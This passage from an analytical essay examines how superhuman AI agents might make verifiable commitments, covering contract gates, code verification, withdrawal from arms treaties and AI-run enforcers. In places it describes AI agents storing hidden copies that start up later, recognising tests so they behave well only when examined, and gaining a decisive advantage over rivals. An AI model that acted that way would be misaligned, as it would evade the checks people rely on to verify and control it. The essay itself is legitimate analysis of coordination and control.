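Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agency's AI agent arranging a family's trip. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5. The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee until the agent proves it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, after which the family can't withhold the fee.

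Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every moment while the contract runs, even if the agent is malicious. The parties no longer have to trust the agent, but they still have to trust that:

- the checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the Airlock is running the software they agreed on;
- the models cover everything the operations can do;
- the Airlock's records match what is happening in the world;
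- the written terms capture what the parties wanted;
- the agent has no other way to affect what the contract protects.

They can check the Airlock's software through remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a report of what program is running. They then have to trust the chip, which a superhuman agent with physical access might be able to tamper with.

The last condition on the list matters most for arms control. Suppose two agents, A and B, agree to cap the size of their training runs, and each puts its declared data centres behind an Airlock. Every job then needs a proof that it stays under the cap, so neither agent can break the agreement at those sites. But if A has another data centre that B doesn't know about, A can train whatever it likes there while every proof at the declared sites remains valid. The mechanism would prevent cheating at declared sites, but the agents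 would still need a way to find undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors long have.

The parties might be able to close this gap for a few kinds of asset. If a weapon needed a rare material and they had put all of it under such a mechanism, an undeclared factory could not build the weapon. They would still have to be sure they had found all of the material.

### Is the code on display the code in control?

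Program equilibrium assumes that the program each agent shows is the one that will act. Clifton and colleagues had suggested that an AGI could let its rivals study copies of itself, and a reader asked how a rival would know that a copy was genuine. One co-author agreed that this was an important question and that the case for optimism can be overstated by skipping such practical difficulties. The co-author knew of no work on open-source games that really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other's actual code. The co-author thought AGIs might solve the problem in ways humans can't anticipate, but might also find new ways to deceive each other, and considered it unclear which ability would grow faster.

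A digital signature would not be enough, because it shows only who vouched for a file, not what the file controls. B could instead ask to read the code on the machine A uses to negotiate. But that machine might be running a harmless spokesman for a more powerful agent elsewhere. Allowing this would also be risky for A, especially if it had no other copies.

Joint custody would help prevent A from swapping its program after B had read it. Both agents, or a third party they trusted, would guard the hardware that ran the program. B would still need to know that this program controlled A's weapons and factories. The surest way to arrange that would be to connect the weapons and factories to the guarded machine and remove every other means of controlling them. A would then give up much of its independence before knowing whether B would do the same, so the two agents would probably have to hand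 over control in small steps.

The agents could go further and build a successor together. They would agree on how it should make decisions, build it with both watching every step, hand over everything they owned, and shut themselves down. Neither would have to understand the other's existing mind, which might be extremely complex, because both would have seen how the new one was made. The successor could keep promises that its builders could not, since there would no longer be two parties to betray each other. Building it would enforce a bargain but would not help the agents reach one, because they would still have to agree on how much weight it gave to each builder's goals.

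A jointly built system could also have the more modest role of an arbitrator, which Leskelä describes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. It would examine agents and report whether they meant to keep their commitments, without punishing anyone. Because several agents of similar ability would build it, none could easily bias it in secret. It might need far more computing power than any of them, and it would have to keep growing as they did. Leskelä doubts that even this extra power would always be enough, because humans, with billions of neurons, have spent years trying to understand a worm with 302.

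None of these arrangements rules out hidden copies. An agent could store one before the handover and program it to start up years later. Leskelä raises a similar worry, that an agent might secretly change something in the world around it before rebuilding itself to be readable. Suppose A assigns probability *h* to B's visible program controlling everything B has, and assumes that otherwise a hidden copy is building the weapon. If A refrains, its expected payoff is 4*h*. If A builds, B's program reads this in A's code and builds too, so A gets 2 whether or not B has a hidden copy. A should therefore refrain only if *h* is above one half, and the threshold would be higher if being the only one without the weapon were worse than 0.

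Sharper perception would raise *h*, but a stored copy would still be hard to find because it is just data, which uses no electricity and could fit in a small container. The computers and factories a copy needs to do much harm are easier to find, so agents would probably do better to look for unexplained hardware than for hidden files. Finding no such hardware would be less reassuring about cyberattacks, since a copy might break into other people's computers and use those.

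Even the genuine code may be of limited use. Program equilibrium assumes that the code can be analysed, but today's AI systems run on neural networks with vast numbers of learned parameters, or weights. Lin and colleagues consider these weights incomprehensible to other agents. A rival with the weights can run a copy of the agent in as many simulated situations as it likes, but if the copy can recognise a test, it can behave well there and differently elsewhere. The agent may also keep learning after the inspection, so that its weights are no longer the ones B studied.

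Leskelä suggests that superhuman systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to understand, because others would trade more readily with an agent they understood. If so, early superhuman agents would be bad at making their promises believable, and later ones would be better. Agents that share an origin or many components might also understand each other well before strangers could, and could then vouch for each other to third parties.

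If an unreadable agent were put behind a simple gate like the Airlock, a rival might need to understand only the gate, not the agent. This seems the most practical form of the idea, but it works only for terms that the parties can state exactly and for assets they can place behind the gate. Leskelä is sceptical of simple mechanisms in complicated environments, partly because a clever agent may arrange its surroundings so that it can still defect.

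When agents act for states, the promise has to bind the government, because the government can ignore or replace its agent. A government could bind itself only by handing a mechanism control over weapons or data centres and giving up the power to take it back. A rival might find that convincing, but few governments are likely to accept it.

### When binding promises make things worse

Devices that make promises believable also make threats believable. An agent that can prove it will attack unless it gets its way is in a stronger position than one that might be bluffing. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that some contracts might need extra approval.

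Leskelä thinks promises to cooperate may benefit more than threats from letting others read an agent's code. If checking a commitment takes effort from both sides, the target of a threat can refuse to take part, and the threatener then can't prove the threat is real. But simple automatic devices suit destructive threats, and they are easier to understand without the target's help. Leskelä gives the example of Cold War systems, presumably built by the Soviet Union, in which sensors alone could trigger nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union told outsiders little about these systems, which weakened them as a deterrent.

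A worse danger is that stronger commitment could make the clash of incompatible demands described earlier more likely. In that bargaining example, war left A with 0.5 of the prize and B with 0.3. Suppose that if neither commits in advance, they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A can instead commit in advance to fight unless it gets 0.68, and B can do the same for 0.48. An agent that has not committed gives way to one that has. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

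| | B stays flexible | B commits to 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| **A commits to 0.68** | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.30 |

Each agent wants to commit if the other stays flexible and to stay flexible if the other commits. If they cannot tell which of them will give way, there is an equilibrium in which each commits 80 per cent of the time, and they fight 64 per cent of the time. A's expected payoff is then 0.536 and B's is 0.336, so both would be better off if neither could commit.

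Reading each other's code doesn't necessarily help. If B reads that A has already bound itself to demand 0.68, B's best response is to give way. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself first, preferably before reading anything that might persuade it to demand less. Greater intelligence could speed up this race, because an agent might predict its rival's demand and commit to its own long before the two exchange a message. A wiser agent might also foresee the danger and wait, but waiting helps only if the other agent waits too.

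Agents could protect themselves by making their commitments conditional. A's program might demand 0.68 but settle for 0.6 if it finds that B's program has also made a demand and contains a matching clause. If both programs include this clause, clashing demands lead to a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B instead of war. But both clauses have to name the same fallback. If A's clause names 0.65 for A and B's names 0.45 for B, the fallbacks add up to 1.1, so they clash just as the original demands did. The agents could add a second clause for clashing fallbacks, but they might disagree about that as well.

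Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed another reply, the safe Pareto improvement, which needs less agreement about who should get what. Each agent sends a delegate with instructions to bargain exactly as the agent would have done. The only change is that if the delegates' demands clash, they replace the war with something less destructive that gives both agents more. In this example, they could draw lots for the whole prize, with A having a 60 per cent chance of winning, the same as its chance of winning the war. Both agents would avoid the losses from fighting.

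If the delegates still commit 80 per cent of the time, the demands clash as often as before, but A now expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. Each gains 0.064. The change is safe because neither agent can lose by it, whatever the delegates demand. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division or predict which of them would have given way.

The delegates must treat the drawing of lots as if it were as bad as a war. Otherwise they might make tougher demands because they had less to fear from a clash, and the guarantee that neither agent ends up worse off would no longer hold. Leskelä notes that the agents therefore need a credible way to commit their delegates to these altered incentives. The loser of the draw must also be unable to start the war anyway, so something other than the loser has to control the prize or the loser's weapons when the lots are drawn.

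## Could superhuman agents make an agreement that no party can leave?

The best-known arms-control treaties all let their members withdraw lawfully, so even perfect monitoring would find no violation when a state leaves after proper notice. Agents that wanted a lasting agreement would therefore need more than good verification.

### How states have left

The usual withdrawal clause in arms control treaties lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must tell the other parties what the events were, but it generally judges for itself whether they qualify (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). Under the Washington Naval Treaty, a state could withdraw without giving a reason.

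| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea announced its exit in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody has left |
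| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | 6 months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026 |

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for reasons unrelated to cheating. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice without accusing it of a violation. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), Bush said that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Better satellites would not have kept the United States in the treaty, since they could only have confirmed that Russia was complying.

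In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended it a day before the period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, blaming hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that it needed only one more day's notice. Many members have never recognised the withdrawal, and Finke notes that the United States still considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. Inspectors could not have settled this dispute, because it was about whether the treaty still applied.

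The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended partly because of the dispute over Russia's missile test. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw. The treaty ended that August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned. American officials had also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles freely, so proof that Russia was complying might not have saved the treaty.

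### Why states want a way out

Governments sign treaties without knowing what the world will be like in twenty years, so more of them will join if an exit clause lets them leave. Helfer adds that a state with a lawful way out has less reason to stay and cheat secretly. But if leaving is too easy, the other members will hesitate to rely on the treaty. Long notice periods are a compromise. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that they let a state leave but make it harder to do so suddenly for a quick advantage.

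*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 international agreements. More than half of the security agreements in the sample had none, so the treaties in the table are not typical of security agreements. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that only 13 agreements in a later sample, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

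Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a state can withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. An earlier draft of the convention listed disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely, but the drafters could not agree on the list.

States don't often use their right to withdraw from treaties. Helfer reports that between 1945 and 2004, members withdrew from only 191 of 5,416 multilateral agreements. A treaty between two rivals is more fragile because it ends as soon as either leaves.

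The right notice period depends on how quickly a departing party could arm. Suppose a party gives six months' notice, obeys the treaty until the notice expires, and then needs 18 months to build the forbidden weapon, so its rival has 24 months to prepare. If the party can arm by loading a different program, the rival has six months.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Superhuman agents could plan a response much faster, but they would still have to wait for factories and power stations.

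### A promise that both sides know will fail

A party may also want to leave because it has become stronger since it signed. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States in 1922, but by 1934 it was demanding equality. Such a shift in power can lead to war even if both sides foresee it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power are a common cause of preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over territory that would make its owner stronger.

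A two-year example shows how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. A is stronger now and would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, but B is growing, and by next year A's chance will be only 20 per cent. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, but the fighting destroys a fifth of it.

If they fight this year, 1.6 of the total of 2 survives, so A expects 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 and B expects 0.16. If they fight next year, 0.8 of that year's prize survives, so A expects 0.16 and B expects 0.64.

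B could offer A 0.8 of the prize each year. A would then get 1.6 in total and B would get 0.4, which is better for both than fighting now. But next year B will be able to get 0.64 by fighting, so it will not settle for 0.2, leaving A at most 0.36 that year. Even if B gives up this year's whole prize, A gets only 1.36 in total, compared with 1.44 from an immediate war. A foresees this and attacks now, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

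Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. Here the shift (the increase in what B can get by fighting) is 0.48, and the surplus (the amount an immediate war would destroy) is 0.4. The next table shows what happens if A's decline is smaller or larger.

| A's chance of winning next year | Most that B can believably promise A in total | What A expects from war now | Result |
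|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.68 | 1.44 | A deal is possible |
| 40% | 1.52 | 1.44 | A deal is possible |
| 20% | 1.36 | 1.44 | War |
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.44 | War |

B can give A enough this year to compensate for its decline only if A's chance stays above 30 per cent. Powell mentions that loans or outside help could ease the problem. In the 20 per cent case, an extra 0.08 this year would be enough, but a lender would need some way to make B repay once it is stronger.

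Better information can make war more likely. Powell describes how Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. He also points to long civil wars, in which both sides keep fighting for years after learning each other's strength. He calls the focus on commitment a bet based on limited evidence, and acknowledges that the shifts in power his condition requires may seem implausibly large.

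Sudden shifts in power are less implausible for AI. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps. Work by Fearon, which Goldstein cites, suggests that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. Agents that renegotiated every day could adjust to a rival's steady growth, but not to a breakthrough that changed the balance of power overnight.

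If B promised to stop growing, it would give up the strength it needed to protect its share in later negotiations. Goldstein describes the same difficulty in a dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves, where any compromise would change who was stronger.

### A jointly trusted enforcer

In the example, A attacks because B will soon have an army that can overturn the deal. If both handed their weapons this year to an enforcer that guaranteed A 0.8 and B 0.2 each year, B's growth would no longer threaten A, and they could avoid the war.

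The essay *Freeing Thucydides* argues that AI could make such an enforcer possible, an idea it credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. It predicts that rivalry over the future will end either with one actor outgrowing everyone else or with the rivals negotiating and giving up their military power in return for a guaranteed share. In the second case, an AI system would hold the weapons and follow agreed rules indefinitely, since it would not die and would have no external rivals.

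The argument for a negotiated handover assumes that AI systems can construct such a deal and that the humans in charge trust their AI systems. For the first premise, the essay suggests methods like those described earlier, such as building the enforcer together, and argues that the AI systems could tolerate some remaining doubt if the deal were much better than the alternative. For the second, it predicts that humans will trust their AI systems because these systems will already run much of the economy and the armed forces by then, and because the alternative may be a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months. If the agents controlled the weapons themselves, only the first premise would matter.

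The essay's historical precedents are the American states, which gave control of their armed forces to a federal government, and the European Union. Neither is strong evidence that such an agreement would be permanent. The American constitution has no exit clause, and when eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the federal government fought a four-year war to keep them in. The European Union has an exit clause, with a two-year period for negotiating terms, and Britain used it to leave in 2020.

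Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses a similar enforcer, an impartial AI-run military, in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The paper explains that such a force has never been feasible among human states because everyone would compete to capture it. It suggests that jointly built AI systems might resist capture, and its conclusion is more hopeful than not that some combination of mechanisms could enforce a major deal.

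An enforcer would also have to stay stronger than the parties. If B kept the right to do research, it might eventually invent a weapon that the enforcer could not stop. The rules could stay fixed, but the enforcer would have to keep improving or limit what the parties could invent. If it improved by rewriting itself, the parties would need some assurance that each new version would follow the old rules.

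One comment on the essay objects that rising stakes could cause a war before anyone makes a deal, because each side may find the risk of losing everything intolerable. The essay argues that rising stakes would increase the pressure to negotiate, but they also increase the pressure to attack first. Another comment says that the argument needs to explain why AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of one actor taking everything. The essay concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse and that one actor may gain a decisive advantage while the others are still building trust.

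These objections are serious, and the two-year example strengthens them. Suppose the enforcer will be ready next year, after B has grown. B will then refuse any terms worth less than the 0.64 it could win by force, so A still expects at most 1.36 from waiting and still attacks. The enforcer must be ready before B grows, because afterwards it can guarantee only terms the stronger side will accept.

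### Reasons to refuse permanent terms

Even if a trustworthy enforcer existed, an agent might not want to bind itself forever, because the terms could turn out to be disastrous. For example, the agreement might forbid the only defence against a danger that nobody had foreseen.

Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 from an agreement, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a later discovery will make it lose 300 instead. If nobody can leave, the agreement is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so the agent should refuse. A clause that let either side leave would allow the agent to avoid the loss of 300, but its rival might use the same clause to gain an advantage. If the rival did this 30 per cent of the time when there was no such discovery, and the agent then lost 20 instead of gaining 10, the agreement would be worth just under 1.

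The parties could instead let an arbiter decide who may leave. If the arbiter recognised 90 per cent of real disasters and refused all other requests, the agreement would be worth 8.

| Who decides whether a party may leave | Value of the agreement to the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody may leave | −5.5 |
| Each party decides for itself | 0.95 |
| A trusted arbiter decides | 8 |

States have usually insisted on judging for themselves whether extraordinary events justify leaving a treaty, because they had no arbiter they trusted to decide. Forethought suggests a related clause that would let a future AI model cancel a deal if it concluded that the parties had misjudged the terms given what they could have known. Superhuman agents could probably find a better judge than states have. Letting that judge, but no single party, end a long agreement may be the best way to make it acceptable.

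States have also dealt with uncertainty by limiting how long an agreement lasts. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) finds that states use fixed terms more when the future is more uncertain and when they are more averse to risk. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought warns that two sides who know an agreement is about to expire may race for a stronger position in the next negotiation. If power had shifted by then, they would face A and B's problem again.

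Outsiders are another reason to let parties leave an agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel landmines. They feared Russia, which had never joined, so honesty among the members could not have removed their reason for leaving.

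Finke recommends a withdrawal clause for an AI treaty mainly because an outsider might catch up, and would omit the clause if no outsider could. Suppose two agents cap their computing power at 100 units each while an outsider has 10 units and doubles its total every year. The outsider passes them in the fourth year. The members could let their cap rise with the strongest outsider's computing power, which would protect them without letting either leave but would weaken the limit. Or the enforcer could restrain the outsider by force, which might preserve the agreement but would impose rules the outsider had never accepted.

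### A leader that expects to win

An agent that is nearly certain to win a war with very few losses may gain very little from any agreement. In the bargaining model, it already expects to get nearly the whole prize by fighting, and no agreement can give it more than the whole prize. Goldstein notes that bargaining models stop being useful when one side is vastly stronger, since people do not negotiate with the ants they step on.

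Forethought argues that rivals should therefore make some deals early, while each still fears losing. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything, and will end up with 10,000 units while the other has 1. Each side values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so with even odds of winning, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. An equal split would give each of them 5,000.

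The table extends the example to less even odds. "Left to share" is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

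An equal split is possible only while the leader's chance of winning is below about 92 per cent, because above that the leader will want more than half. If both sides expect that within a year one of them will have a 99 per cent chance of winning, but don't know which, they would lose more than nine tenths of the surplus by waiting.

Such a deal is a form of insurance, and it works only if the side that ends up ahead cannot cancel it. If the two sides agree to an equal split that either can leave with three months' notice, and one later learns that it is almost certain to win, it will give notice and take the 10,000. An exit clause makes a state more willing to sign an ordinary treaty, but it would make this deal nearly worthless.

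The case for dealing early also depends on how the agents value resources. An agent that values every unit equally would give up a guaranteed 5,000 units for anything better than an even chance of getting 10,000. The smallest guaranteed shares that two such agents would accept add up to slightly more than 10,000 units at any odds, so neither would give up units for insurance. They might still want to avoid the losses from racing and fighting, which this example leaves out. A rival would have to know how an agent values resources to tell which of these gains were available.

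Forethought recognises that an early deal means making enormous decisions before anyone understands them well. The parties could limit the damage by committing only part of their future resources or by including a clause that voids the deal if it proves ill-judged. They would also have to choose a way to enforce the deal while AI enforcement was still untested. If they waited until it had been shown to work, one of them might already be too far ahead to be willing to sign.

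One of the methods Forethought discusses needs less trust at the start. Both sides would grow while keeping roughly the same balance of power, and each would respond to small violations by the other. This would prevent the large shift in power that led A to attack B, as long as neither side could make a decisive breakthrough in secret. It would also give the agents time to test an enforcer before they handed over their weapons.

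An agent with stable goals of its own might remain content with a permanent agreement, but states change their policies more often. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined it, and then gave notice that it would leave again as one president replaced another. If agents acted for states, a permanent agreement would have to prevent later governments from taking the weapons back, even if voters had elected them to do so.
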